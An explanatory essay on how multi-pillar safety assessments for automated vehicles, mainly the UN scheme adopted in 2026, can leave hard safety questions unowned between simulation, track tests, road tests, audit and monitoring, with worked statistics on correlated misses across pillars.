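# How hard safety questions lose their owner between testing, simulation, audit and documentation

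## What a multi-pillar safety assessment is

A multi-pillar safety assessment combines several separate kinds of evidence to determine whether a complex system is safe enough to use. Regulators call each kind a pillar. Track tests are one pillar, for example, and computer simulation is another. The best-known scheme is in the United Nations rules for automated driving systems, the hardware and software that take over the whole task of driving a vehicle. Aircraft certification and the release of advanced AI models divide the work in a similar way.

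The reason to divide a safety assessment into pillars is that each testing method has its own blind spots. The risk is that people working on one pillar may leave a hard question to those working on another, who may pass it on again or answer an easier version, until nobody has to answer the original question.

### Why road miles are not enough

The most direct way to prove an automated car safe would be to drive it a very long way and count the crashes. But fatal crashes are so rare that the distance becomes absurd. Suppose they occur at random, at a constant rate of λ per mile. The chance of driving R miles without one is then e^(−λR). To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, the tester needs a crash-free distance long enough to push that chance down to 5%:

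R = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

Driving in the United States kills roughly one person per 100 million miles, so R, the required distance, is about 300 million miles. Researchers at the RAND Corporation used a slightly higher rate, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and arrived at 275 million miles, a figure repeated in *Certified Control* (2021), a paper on verifiable safety for self-driving cars. With a stricter target of 7.1 failures per billion miles and a safety factor of two, *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) gets about 844 million miles. All these figures assume a perfect record, and a single fatal crash would increase the required distance.

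The formula also assumes that the car stays the same. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) points out that the constant-rate model may fit an unchanging vehicle in statistically unchanging conditions, but developers expect their systems to improve with experience. According to *Certified Control*, any change to the code invalidates the statistical evidence collected before it. That seems too strong for a trivial fix, but it is broadly right, because the earlier miles were driven by a different version of the car.

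Waymo, the American robotaxi company, passed 100 million driverless miles in 2025. It accumulated those miles while carrying the public, over many versions of its software, so they don't help a regulator who must decide before a service opens.

### What each pillar can and cannot show

The UN scheme is called the New Assessment/Test Method. Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, list its five pillars: simulation, physical tests on a proving ground, tests on public roads, an audit, and in-service monitoring. The tests start from scenarios, which describe traffic situations such as another car cutting in. The relevant scenarios depend on the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the manufacturer intends the system to work. A system for dry motorways does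 not have to handle a snow-covered village street, but it must detect when it is about to leave its domain.

Simulation covers the widest range of situations. A developer can run many variations of a scenario, rerun them after changing the software, and include events too dangerous to stage with real people. DGITM's *Use of scenarios to demonstrate the safety of automated road transport systems* (2023), a French transport ministry document that builds on the UN scheme, lists these benefits but also one large drawback: the simulated surroundings and the system's responses to them are less true to life. A simulated pedestrian, for example, steps off the kerb only as programmed. The results are credible only once physical tests have validated the model.

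On a test track, the car and its sensors are real, and engineers control the event. They can stage a dangerous cut-in, measure the response and repeat it with the same settings, so track tests suit rare events that somebody already knows about. Engineers cannot run very many of these tests because each one takes time and staff to set up. The site also limits the road layouts, and the pedestrians are mannequins.

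A road test exposes the system to rain, low sun and other drivers' behaviour, and it may reveal a hazard that nobody had written into a scenario. *Testing predictive automated driving systems* (2022) compares it to a driving licence test. Two test engineers, Lujan Tutusaus and Flix Viñas, report in *New Assessment and Testing Methodology for Vehicle Type Approval* that the carmakers who first proposed the scheme had another purpose for it, since a drive in ordinary traffic can show that the maker has not tuned the system to particular test scenarios. But the tester cannot control or repeat what happens, and bystanders share the risk. DGITM would reserve road tests for cases where other methods are impossible or unrepresentative and the risk is acceptable. A few weeks of driving also give a regulator almost no information about an event that happens once in a hundred million miles.

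Auditors check whether the manufacturer has identified the relevant hazards, designed against them and tested the design. They also examine its safety management system, the rules and procedures by which it controls risk over the vehicle's life. DGITM considers risk assessment, safe design and the manufacturer's own validation tests together much more robust than a limited number of physical or virtual tests. That is plausible where the manufacturer's tests are good, since it can run far more of them than an authority can. However, auditors read about the car's behaviour and do not observe it, so they may find a company's procedures orderly and still miss that its car misreads one particular kind of junction.

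In-service monitoring collects data from cars already on the road. It is the only pillar that comes close to the mileages calculated above. It can reveal problems the other four missed, which can then be turned into new scenarios, but by then the public is already exposed. *Testing predictive automated driving systems* states that monitoring after release is meant partly to reduce the need to test every combination before approval. Some questions are therefore deliberately moved from testing to monitoring, which is acceptable as long as the monitoring data is enough to answer them.

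### How the safety case joins the pillars

The UN rules use a safety case to turn five bodies of evidence into one decision. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, identifies the safety case as the emphasis of the UN draft. Where the law requires approval before sale, the manufacturer writes the case and an authority judges it.

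Op den Camp and de Gelder show what goes into such an assessment, with examples from an earlier UN regulation on automated lane keeping. For specific requirements, such as a minimum following distance, the manufacturer can supply a table of pass-or-fail test results. Other requirements are general, such as the rule that the system must not cause any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision. A list of passed tests cannot show that a system meets this rule, so the manufacturer has to argue which collisions are foreseeable, which of them a competent human could prevent, and why the system avoids those. The regulation sets no strict measure for soft requirements, such as keeping the car steady in its lane so as not to confuse other road users. For these, the manufacturer describes how the system behaves and how it checked that behavior.

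They also describe a way to reduce much of this to a number. For every scenario in the operational design domain, the assessor multiplies how often the car will meet it by the probability of a crash and by the harm that such a crash would do, and then adds up the results:

risk = Σ (exposure × crash probability × harm)

This sum combines evidence from several pillars. Exposure comes from recorded driving on real roads, crash probability from simulation, and confidence in the simulation from physical tests. The sum's weakness is that a scenario missing from the database contributes zero, however dangerous it is.

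An authority can run its own tests to confirm the manufacturer's results. The European Commission's *ADS* (2026) (automated driving system), a proposal to clarify the draft, would let the assessor choose scenarios for these tests using the system description and the claims in the safety case. The tests would then be based partly on the manufacturer's own account of what matters. Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, warned more broadly in comments to the US road safety regulator that a safety case risks becoming a "documentation exercise" without meaningful independent evaluation.

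### From the carmakers' proposal to the 2026 vote

The multi-pillar scheme dates from 2018 or earlier, though accounts of it usually start in 2019, when the international carmakers' association, OICA, took it to the United Nations. *Task Force on Automated Vehicle Testing (TFAV)*, a page on the vehicle rulemaking archive GlobalAutoRegs, records that a UN task force whose creation was agreed in March 2018 was already working from three OICA pillars: track or laboratory tests of worst cases, a real-world drive and an audit. OICA set out the idea in November 2018 in its *Proposal for the Future Certification of Automated/Autonomous Driving Systems* (2018).

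The UN working party on automated vehicles was due to consider the paper in January 2019 but ran out of time. OICA's *Future Certification of Automated Driving Systems* (2019), an update for the same session, had already changed "3-pillar" to "multi-pillar". In March the carmakers presented the approach to the working party's parent body, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations. The American representative welcomed it, and the Japanese representative offered to exchange views.

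The carmakers' version had three pillars, with simulation as part of the audit. The UN's experts made simulation a separate pillar and added in-service monitoring as another, bringing the total to five. The World Forum adopted a first master document on the method in June 2021, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *New Assessment/Test Method for Automated Driving (NATM)* (2021), and received a second version a year later.

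Binding text took until 2026, and by then the emphasis had shifted. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative explained that March that the drafts rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The benchmark is a "competent and careful human driver", and the manufacturer must show that the system meets it with a safety case that draws on simulation, track tests and road tests.

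On 24 June 2026 the World Forum voted for two parallel instruments with different legal standing, as *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) explains. One of them, Global Technical Regulation 26, is a shared technical standard under a 1998 agreement whose parties include the United States, Canada and China. The vote was enough to establish it, under the procedure described in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety regulator, NHTSA. The regulation binds no manufacturer until a country writes it into national law.

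UN Regulation 185 is still a draft under a 1958 agreement among countries that require approval before sale, including the European Union's members and Japan. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties on 30 July 2026 and gave them six months to object, which runs to about 30 January 2027. The regulation counts as adopted at the end of that period unless more than one-fifth of the parties disagree. Sandhu and colleagues are therefore premature in calling it adopted, and the timeline of roughly a month for the new rules to take effect in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* does not apply to Regulation 185. Enough objections to block it look unlikely, since France, Germany, Japan, Norway and Sweden all welcomed the draft in January 2026. In October, before the deadline, experts held a first workshop on putting both instruments into practice.

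### Counterparts in aviation and frontier AI

Aircraft makers also gather several kinds of evidence, as do frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models. In aviation, the applicant and the authority agree on how to show that the design meets each requirement, such as by analysis or a flight test. This is called a means of compliance. An AI company typically tests its strongest models and responds to the results under its own published rules, called a frontier safety framework, and reports on each release in a document called a system card.

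| UN rules for automated driving | Aircraft certification | Frontier AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Engineering analysis and simulators | Tests of the model in simulated settings |
| Track test | Laboratory and ground tests | Capability tests and staged attacks by experts |
| Road test | Flight test | Trial use by staff or selected customers |
| Audit | Oversight of the design organisation | Internal review, sometimes with outside assessors |
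| In-service monitoring | Reports of faults and incidents in service | Monitoring for misuse and incidents |
| Safety case | Certification plan and compliance reports | System card, sometimes a safety case |

The last column is the loosest match. An AI company can test the actual model from the start, and it simulates the situation in which the model acts. The company also usually decides for itself whether the evidence is good enough for release, whereas an aircraft maker needs a certificate from an authority.

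### Whether the pillars together are enough

In January 2022 the UN working party reviewed the second version of the master document, which had grown from 46 pages to 103. China's expert asked how to apply the pillars and how to ensure that "the combination of the four pillars was sufficient". (The document had five pillars, and the session record in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2021) doesn't include a reason for the difference.) The co-chair of the drafting group, from Canada, referred the expert to Chapter 4, "Applying a Multi-pillar Approach to the NATM". The record contains no follow-up, so the only recorded answer to the question about sufficiency is a reference to a chapter on application. Such records are summaries, and the delegates may have said more.

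Lujan Tutusaus and Flix Viñas list two assessments among the audit's tasks in a multi-pillar method: how the pillars complement each other and how well the scenarios cover the whole field. The auditor still needs a standard for what is enough, and three years later researchers were still working on one. Op den Camp and de Gelder call choosing scenarios that sufficiently cover the operational design domain one of the largest challenges in practice, and describe a European project to develop measures of coverage. They also leave open how to turn "competent and careful" driving into numbers that a system can pass or fail. The method they cite for doing so had a proof of concept for one skill, keeping a safe distance behind another car on a motorway.

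## When passing a question on leaves it without an owner

When China's expert asked whether the pillars were sufficient together, the reply cited a chapter number. Engineers who write safety files also refer questions elsewhere, on a smaller scale and usually for good reasons. For example, a simulation team that cannot model something properly says so and leaves the question to the track test. Whether this does any harm depends on what the track team does next.

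A hand-off occurs when one pillar, meaning the people who carry out that part of the assessment, leaves all or part of a question for another to answer. The owner of a question is the pillar, body or person that must produce evidence on it and can hold up approval if the evidence is missing. A question is unowned if it falls within the scheme's purpose, at least one pillar has passed it on, and no pillar is bound to answer it. A team that has agreed to look into a question is not bound to answer it if its failure to do so would not delay approval.

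Vague wording also makes it harder to notice that a question is unanswered. The software engineer Ian Sommerville, in *Models for Responsibility Assignment*, considers it too vague to make a security officer responsible for "all aspects of building security". He would restate the duty as goals, such as keeping unauthorised people out of controlled areas, and attach evidence to each, such as entry logs. Similarly, everyone involved in approving a car might claim to own the question "Is it safe around the police?", and nobody could tell what evidence was missing. They would notice much more easily that nobody had answered "Does the car stay stopped at a green light for as long as an officer holds up a hand?"

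### What makes a hand-off sound

A hand-off is sound if the receiver meets four conditions:

1. The receiver has accepted the question, knowing what it is.
2. The receiver has a method able to answer it.
3. The receiver gets the information that the method needs.
4. The receiver can hold up approval until the answer arrives.

A team that is passed a safety question becomes its owner if it accepts the question and has the power to hold up approval. To answer the question, it also needs a workable method and the necessary information. If it has the power but no workable method, it should block approval, which is awkward but makes the problem visible. Under a deadline, it may be more tempted to answer an easier question instead.

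Sommerville's list of ways responsibility goes wrong includes three that are similar to these conditions. An organisation may assign a task but never tell the person who is supposed to do it. It may choose someone without the competence or resources. Or it may give someone responsibility without authority, as when a manager has to cut costs but head office makes all the staffing decisions. Sommerville also notes that tasks most often go unassigned when designers consider only what normally happens. A police officer overriding the traffic lights is an example of an exception they could miss.

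Machine learning makes it harder to provide the method that is needed. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) explains that developers use machine learning partly because they cannot fully specify what the car should recognise. The people who must show that the trained system does what its designers intended then inherit this difficulty. In the paper's example, a system rates an object as 83% likely to be a pedestrian in one video frame and only 26% likely in the next, though a person could not tell the frames apart. A test team that receives such a system without a specification has no clear standard to test it against.

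### Following the references

A simplified model helps show where hand-offs lead. Suppose a scheme has n pillars, and on a given question each pillar's team either gives evidence, names another pillar, or stays silent. If we start with any team and follow the references, then after at most n of them we either reach a team that gives evidence or stays silent, or return to a pillar we have already visited.

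The path may therefore end in one of four ways. It may reach evidence on the original question, reach evidence on an easier one, enter a loop, or stop at a team that is silent because it never accepted the question. If at least one team has passed the question on and no path reaches evidence on the original question, the question has probably lost its owner.

"Probably" is needed because the model includes what is in the file, not who was required to put it there. A team may volunteer good evidence that nobody required. That answers the question for now, but if the team drops the test after the next software update, approval can go ahead without it.

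Scope exclusions are also harder to classify. DGITM (2022) presents a set of scenarios in which automated vehicles meet the police, and leaves out those involving a failure of the driving system or its connectivity. The limit is sensible if somebody else covers those failures, but a reader has to look elsewhere to find out who.

### A police officer at the junction

Suppose a company wants approval for a driverless taxi in a city where police officers sometimes direct traffic by hand. The question is whether the car obeys them, including at dusk, in rain, and when a passing van briefly hides the officer. That question clearly falls within the purpose of the UN rules, which UN News reports require manufacturers to show that their vehicles follow traffic rules. The simulation, track and road teams could each reasonably answer it, or expect another team to.

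The table shows four invented versions of the company's file.

| Team | Evidence | Loop | Never accepted | Easier question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Names track test | Names track test | Names monitoring | Names track test |
| Track test | Stages 400 varied signals | Names simulation | Names monitoring | Stages one signal at noon |
| Road test | Names track test | Names track test | Names monitoring | Names track test |
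| Audit | Names track test | Names simulation | Names monitoring | Names track test |
| Monitoring | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |

In the version that ends in evidence, the track team accepts the question. It brings in real officers, builds a junction with working lights and varies the gesture, the weather and the view. If the car obeys all 400 signals, the team can use the earlier calculation for crash-free miles to claim with 95% confidence that the car misses fewer than about 0.75% (3/400) of signals like these. That is a modest result for a city with many police officers, but an authority can judge it and ask for more.

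Two teams can each pass a question to the other. The simulation team writes that simulated officers move only as programmed, so the test needs real people. The track team writes that officers signal in too many ways to stage, so simulation has to provide the coverage. Both teams are right, but the file contains only their explanations and no data.

In the version where the receiving team never accepted the question, the other teams all point to in-service monitoring, because the car will meet many real officers on the road. But the monitoring plan counts only collisions, hard braking and calls to remote staff. A car that misreads an officer's raised hand and drives through without hitting anyone triggers none of these. According to UN News, the UN rules require the vehicle to store safety-relevant data, but somebody still has to decide that a misread signal is safety-relevant and work out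 how to find one when the car did not detect the mistake.

Replacing the question with an easier one is the hardest of these failures to spot, because the file contains a real result. The track team tests the car at noon with one officer, who wears a bright jacket and holds an arm straight out. The car stops every time, and the summary reads "response to police signals: pass". A reader has to compare the conditions in the original question with those in the test to find the problem. Once the authority accepts the pass as an answer to the original question, nobody has to produce evidence about dusk, rain or the van.

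Real driverless cars do have trouble with hand signals. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles in November 2026, partly because they had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The remedy is a software update. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, raises further questions, such as what the car should do if it loses sight of the person directing traffic, or if the person waving it through a red light is not a police officer. The recall doesn't prove that the question lacked an owner, because Waymo may have tested hand signals thoroughly and still missed the cases that went wrong.

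### Failures that look similar

An unowned question differs from a danger nobody thought of, because somebody has already written it down, or at least recognised it well enough to pass it on. ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, uses the term "unknown triggering conditions" for circumstances that expose a weakness no one had identified. Burton and McDermid (2023) argue in *Closing the gaps* that some of these conditions will inevitably remain in systems as complex as automated cars. Engineers look for them with more driving and more varied tests. But careful reading may be enough to find an unowned question, since the sentence that passed it on is often in the file.

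Several pillars can also share one error. If the simulation and track teams both use a catalogue of gestures that omits a common local signal, both may report good results and be wrong. The question has owners in this case, so adding another would help only if that owner used a different catalogue.

Openly accepting a risk is different again. An authority may know that the car misreads one signal in a thousand and still approve it, perhaps while keeping it away from stadiums on match days. In that case, someone has looked at the evidence and made a decision that others can challenge. A statement that the remaining risk is acceptable, with no figure or argument to support it, does not count as such a decision.

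Disputes over blame start after someone has been hurt. Burton, Habli and colleagues use "responsibility gap" for cases in which no person deserves moral blame for what an autonomous system did, and "liability gap" for the risk that victims bear their own losses. A law that made manufacturers pay for every crash would close much of the liability gap. The law would give them a good reason to test hand signals at dusk, but would not by itself require anyone to do so before approval.

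In *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues analyse a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. They drew one diagram of the tasks that people and organisations had before the crash, and another of who was answerable or liable after it. Ownership of a safety question belongs in the first diagram. Several tasks there, such as monitoring whether the safety driver was paying attention, are assigned only to the company and not to a named individual.

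### Many hands and boundary areas

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, first published in 1980. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for the result. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), Thompson examines a common excuse: "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If that excuses one person, it excuses all the others too, and nobody is responsible. A loop of hand-offs has the same structure, except that each team can excuse not checking by saying that another team was going to check.

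Thompson proposes that an organisation name, in advance, people who must watch for faults in its structure and correct them or recommend changes, so that everyone knows whom to hold to account if they don't. His cases include the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, where several agencies oversaw drilling and none had overall authority. Unowned questions closely resemble the problem he describes, but he starts from harm to which many people contributed, whereas an unowned question is work that nobody did, and it may never lead to harm.

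Accident researchers have described a similar problem in industry. Jacques Leplat, a French psychologist of work, suggested in 1987 that accidents are most likely in boundary areas, where one controller's (a person's or machine's) territory meets another's, and in overlap areas, where two controllers act on the same thing. At one steelworks, a signal that showed transport workers the state of the blast furnace broke and stayed broken because the furnace and transport departments each waited for the other to repair it.

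The American safety engineer Nancy Leveson made boundaries and overlaps part of a general theory that treats accidents as failures of control. One of her examples is a Milstar military satellite lost because of wrong data in its launch vehicle's software. Nobody had tested the software with the data that would be used in flight, because everyone assumed someone else was doing it.

In another case, American fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994. The controller for the northern area thought a surveillance officer was tracking aircraft there, but the officer thought her responsibility ended further south, at the 36th parallel. In the model's terms, the steelworks had a loop, while the northern controller was relying on a receiver who had never accepted the responsibility.

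Leveson also cites Faverge's suggestion that problems at such boundaries increase with the number of management levels between the workers and their nearest common manager. This is worrying for a multi-pillar assessment because the company's simulation team and the authority's auditors have no common manager. The first person to see both sets of work may be the official deciding on approval.

Questions can also move up and down between engineers, managers and regulators. Burton and McDermid divide the work of keeping a complex system safe into three layers: technical and human factors, management and operations, and regulation and governance. They find that current safety analyses do not model causes that run between these layers.

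Their account of ISO 21448 suggests an example. The standard requires engineers to argue that unknown triggering conditions are sufficiently unlikely, but does not explain how to set the limit. An engineer might expect the regulator to set it, while the regulator may require the manufacturer to demonstrate that the car poses no unreasonable risk. Unless one of them sets a figure or another usable standard, the question of how unlikely is enough can be passed back and forth between them, as the question of hand signals was between the test teams.

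### Shared owners and reversible harms

More than one team can own a question. Sommerville distinguishes joint, divided and delegated responsibility. Delegation is fairly simple because whoever delegates the work remains accountable for it. Division needs more care. If the simulation team covers daylight and the track team covers night, somebody has to check which team covers dusk.

Ownership is hardest to settle when responsibility is joint. Sommerville's example is three people who produce a newsletter and decide among themselves who writes and who does the layout. Suppose two test teams share a duty to examine hand signals. They own the question if either can hold up approval when evidence is missing, even if the other team should have produced it. If each can sign off its own share and stop there, the question may have no owner even though both teams have signed.

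Questions left to monitoring are another hard case for the definition, because monitoring begins after approval and so cannot delay it. Suppose the car is merely slow to move when an officer waves it on. The delays appear in its logs, do little harm, and can be fixed with an update. This question still has an owner if the monitoring team has accepted it and can restrict or suspend the service. That power is a fair substitute for the power to delay approval, as long as the harm is reversible and somebody has decided beforehand what result will trigger action.

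Monitoring cars in use is a poor substitute for answering a safety question beforehand if the car might run over someone. Burton and McDermid discuss a proposal from a British government advisory body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, for a separate regulator to check the performance of cars already in use. Targets of the kind they mention allow one hazardous event in ten million hours. Showing with 95% confidence that the cars meet such a target takes about 30 million hours without a hazardous event. A fleet the size of Waymo's would need about 22 months to drive that long, with every car driving ten hours a day. The regulator could act sooner if things went badly, but it could not show before then that the cars met the target.

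### Does every division of labour have this problem?

Every division of labour has hand-offs, so the concept would pick out nothing if the hand-off itself were the fault. But the invented file that ended in evidence had three hand-offs, as did the one that ended in an easier question. The two files differed in what the track team did with the question it received.

Some evidence also suggests that work is more dangerous where teams' activities overlap. In Leplat's study of the steel industry, these areas were a small share of the total but had 67% of the technical incidents with material damage. The study covers one industry, decades ago, and concerns damaged equipment rather than missed tests, so it justifies little more than a closer look at where teams overlap.

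The objection is stronger when it concerns detail. Anyone can divide a question until some part has no owner, such as a question about left-handed officers at dusk in sleet. Ryan and colleagues accept that it is infeasible to document every decision that could affect the safety of an AI system, so they settle for modelling the key relationships. An approval scheme can reasonably stop at the point where a bad answer would no longer change the decision. If the car does well in heavy rain, few authorities would refuse approval because it had no separate test in sleet, but many would want to know how it performs in darkness. People will disagree about some of the cases in between, and the definition cannot settle those.

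## Why several pillars can miss the same hard question

Different pillars' misses are usually related, because a question that one team misses is often hard for the others too. Suppose two pillars each miss 6% of the questions they ought to answer. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss only 6% of 6%, or about one question in 280. The overlap usually makes the real figure higher.

Software engineers worked out the mathematics of this in the 1980s, while building systems such as flight controls, in which one programming mistake could kill people. One remedy was to have separate teams write versions of the same program, so that if one failed, the others might still work. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that such versions tend to fail together even if the teams work independently.

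### The covariance result

The same reasoning applies to pillars, with safety questions in place of the program's inputs. A pillar misses a question if it fails to produce sound evidence on it, either because its test was inadequate or because it left the question to somebody else. Pick a question q at random from all those the scheme ought to answer, and define:

- a(q): the probability that pillar A misses q
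- b(q): the probability that pillar B misses q
- E[a] and E[b]: the averages of a(q) and b(q) over all questions, which are the two pillars' overall miss rates
- E[ab]: the average of a(q) × b(q) over all questions
- Cov(a, b): the covariance, which is positive if A and B tend to have trouble with the same questions and negative if they tend to have trouble with different ones

Assume that the teams work separately, so that for any particular question, whether A misses it has no effect on whether B does. The chance that both miss q is then a(q) × b(q), and the chance that both miss a randomly chosen question is the average of that product, E[ab]. The covariance is the average of (a − E[a])(b − E[b]). Multiplying out the brackets gives E[ab] − E[a]E[b], and so:

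E[ab] = E[a]E[b] + Cov(a, b)

Anyone who simply multiplies the two miss rates has left out the covariance.

Eckhardt and Lee considered the case where all versions come from the same pool of programmers, so a and b are the same function. The covariance then becomes the variance of the difficulty, which is never negative and is zero only if every input is equally hard. They illustrated this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time, rather than the 25% expected if the coins were independent.

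The effect is much larger if difficulty varies more. Suppose that 90% of questions are easy and each pillar misses 1% of them, while the other 10% are hard and each pillar misses half of those. One pillar's miss rate is:

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059, or 5.9%

If misses were independent, two pillars would both miss 0.059², or 0.35%. The true figure is:

0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.0251, or 2.5%

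The number of questions that both pillars miss is seven times what it would be if their misses were independent. The difference, about 2.2 percentage points, is the covariance. Hard questions are a tenth of the total but make up 99.6% of the questions that both pillars miss. If A misses a question, there is an 85% chance that it is hard, so B's chance of missing it too rises from 5.9% to about 43%.

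More pillars help, but far more slowly than the simple multiplication suggests:

| Number of pillars | All miss, if misses were independent | All miss, with shared difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| 2 | 0.35% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 0.02% | 1.25% |
| 5 | 0.00007% | 0.31% |

Even mild differences in difficulty between inputs matter when the target is strict. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's invented examples, all programmers get about 99% of inputs right, and no more than one programmer in ten gets any given input wrong. To fail less than once in a billion inputs, a system that votes among versions would need 17 of them, whereas the formula that assumes independent failures gives 5.

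Voting can also make matters worse. If 60% of programmers would get a certain input wrong, adding versions makes the wrong answer more likely to win. The two-pillar formula avoids this problem because it assumes that sound evidence from one pillar is enough to expose a danger. An authority that let four passes outweigh one well-founded failure would lose that protection.

### What different methods gain

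Pillars differ from each other more than programmers with the same training do. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to versions developed by different methods, so a and b become separate functions and the covariance can be negative. For example, suppose A and B each have trouble with a tenth of the questions, as before, but a different tenth. Each still misses 5.9% of the questions, but they miss only 0.11% in common, less than the 0.35% expected under independence.

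A good division of labour has this pattern. The simulation team may leave every question about dirty sensors to the track team. Then a(q) is 1 for those questions, but b(q) is close to 0 if the track team answers them well. In a loop of hand-offs, each team leaves the questions to the other, so a(q) and b(q) are both 1.

However, an authority cannot assume that different methods miss different problems. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) see no way to justify assuming negative covariance, where one method tends to be strong where another is weak, in a real application. They conclude that engineers have to measure how far failures depend on each other. Comparing the problems each pillar finds gives a rough estimate of what they all miss, though problems that are hard for every pillar can distort it.

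The UN scheme's pillars use very different methods, but some questions are hard for all of them. One involves the police officer half hidden by a van at dusk, though it is hard for a different reason in each pillar. If the same questions tend to be hard for every pillar, the covariance between the pillars' difficulties is positive even when the causes differ.

The percentages in the worked example don't apply to real schemes. Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could estimate the difficulty of each input for a real program, since that would take many independently written versions. Estimating the difficulty of each safety question would be even harder, because nobody has a complete list of them. But in real schemes too, if the same questions are hard for several pillars, multiplying the pillars' miss rates makes the scheme look safer than it is.

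### The case for redundancy

Extra pillars are still useful. In the worked example, the second pillar cuts the misses by more than half. The best-known experiment on the subject also supports redundancy, although people often cite it as evidence against. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of a program written separately and ran each on a million test cases. They found overwhelming evidence that the versions failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. But as Littlewood and colleagues point out, in the same data, systems of three versions in which two had to agree were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions.

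Reliability varied a good deal around the averages, and some three-version systems were considerably less reliable than some single versions. An authority assessing one particular car therefore can't rely on the average benefit of having several pillars and has to check what the pillars found for that car.

Littlewood and colleagues also describe an experiment with professional programmers in which adding a second version of a program masked about 70% of the failures the first would have had alone. Several Airbus models use different versions of flight-control software, and as of 2001 nobody had reported a catastrophe caused by a software design fault in such a system. The Airbus record is weak evidence that using different versions helps, since each version may have been very reliable on its own.

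Keeping teams separate also has a drawback. Boeing decided against writing several versions of the software for its 777 because it would have had to restrict communication between software and system engineers. That communication helps catch mistakes in the requirements, which separate versions would all inherit. Safety assessors face the same trade-off. A simulation team that knows less about the track team's results is less likely to copy the track team's mistakes, but it is also harder to hand over a question properly between them.

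### When a second argument adds little

A safety case has to turn the pillars' results into confidence that the system is safe, not just count how many pillars found a problem. Even favorable results can affect that confidence in unexpected ways.

British defence guidance once suggested supporting a claim about critical software with two separate arguments, one based on mathematical proof and the other on statistical testing. Bloomfield and Littlewood, in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, examined how far the idea of diversity in systems also applies to such arguments. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, then modelled one case in detail.

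They imagine an expert who must judge whether a safety system will fail less than once in a thousand times it is needed. In one part of the argument, engineers run thousands of tests and see no failures. In the other, they prove that the program matches its specification. The tests depend on a correct oracle, which decides whether each output was right, and the proof depends on a correct specification. Someone who has misunderstood what the system is for may get both the oracle and the specification wrong.

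The model is a Bayesian network, a diagram of which uncertain facts bear on which others, with probabilities attached. It uses the expert's beliefs to calculate how much doubt remains after successful tests and a successful proof. With one set of beliefs, the tests or the proof alone leave a doubt of about 12%, and the two together leave 4.5%. That is a useful reduction, although multiplying the two separate doubts would have given 1.4%.

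With other starting beliefs, the second part adds almost no confidence. In one example, an expert starts out thinking there is a 43% chance that the specification and the oracle are both wrong. A successful proof gives 67.018% confidence, and adding 19,921 tests without a failure raises it only to 67.025%. Nearly all the doubt left after the proof comes from the possibility that both are wrong, and in the model a wrong oracle would have passed the system anyway. An authority would be in much the same position if its simulation and track results were based on the same incomplete catalogue of police gestures.

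Adding a second part can even lower confidence. In another example, the expert starts with 80% confidence in the claim. A successful proof alone would raise this to 96.6%, and 10,006 tests without a failure would alone raise it to 99.96%. But with both, confidence is only 96.7%, so adding the successful proof to the tests increases the doubt from 0.04% to 3.3%.

This happens because the expert starts out almost sure that the specification is right but gives the program only about a 1% chance of being faultless. A successful proof is therefore unlikely if the specification is right, but the model assumes that the proof always succeeds if the specification is wrong. Success thus makes a wrong specification more plausible, and with it a wrong oracle, which weakens the evidence from the tests.

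Littlewood and Wright concede that some of these beliefs look unlikely for a real expert, and they take no position on whether the effect occurs in practice. Their pessimistic assumptions about wrong specifications and oracles also strengthen the effect. Still, the reasoning is familiar, because an experienced assessor will wonder whether a simulator is realistic if a simulated car drives through a million difficult junctions without one near miss. Whether that result adds confidence in the car's safety depends on what else could have produced it.

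### When each pillar relaxes

The calculations so far assume that each pillar's team works as hard as it would alone. But a team with limited time may reasonably spend less time on a difficult question if it thinks another team will also look at that question.

Go back to the example and suppose that both pillars now miss 80% of the hard questions instead of 50%, with no change on the easy ones. The share that both miss becomes:

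0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.8² = 0.0641, or 6.4%

One pillar working alone missed 5.9%, so two relaxed pillars are worse than a single diligent one. The drop in effort has to be large, because adding a second pillar raises the overall miss rate only when each pillar misses more than about 77% of the hard questions. The miss rate on the hard questions starts to rise sooner, when each pillar misses more than 71% of them. If each missed 75%, the overall miss rate would fall slightly, to 5.6%, and someone who watched only that figure would think the second pillar was helping, even though the share of hard questions missed would rise from 50% to 56%.

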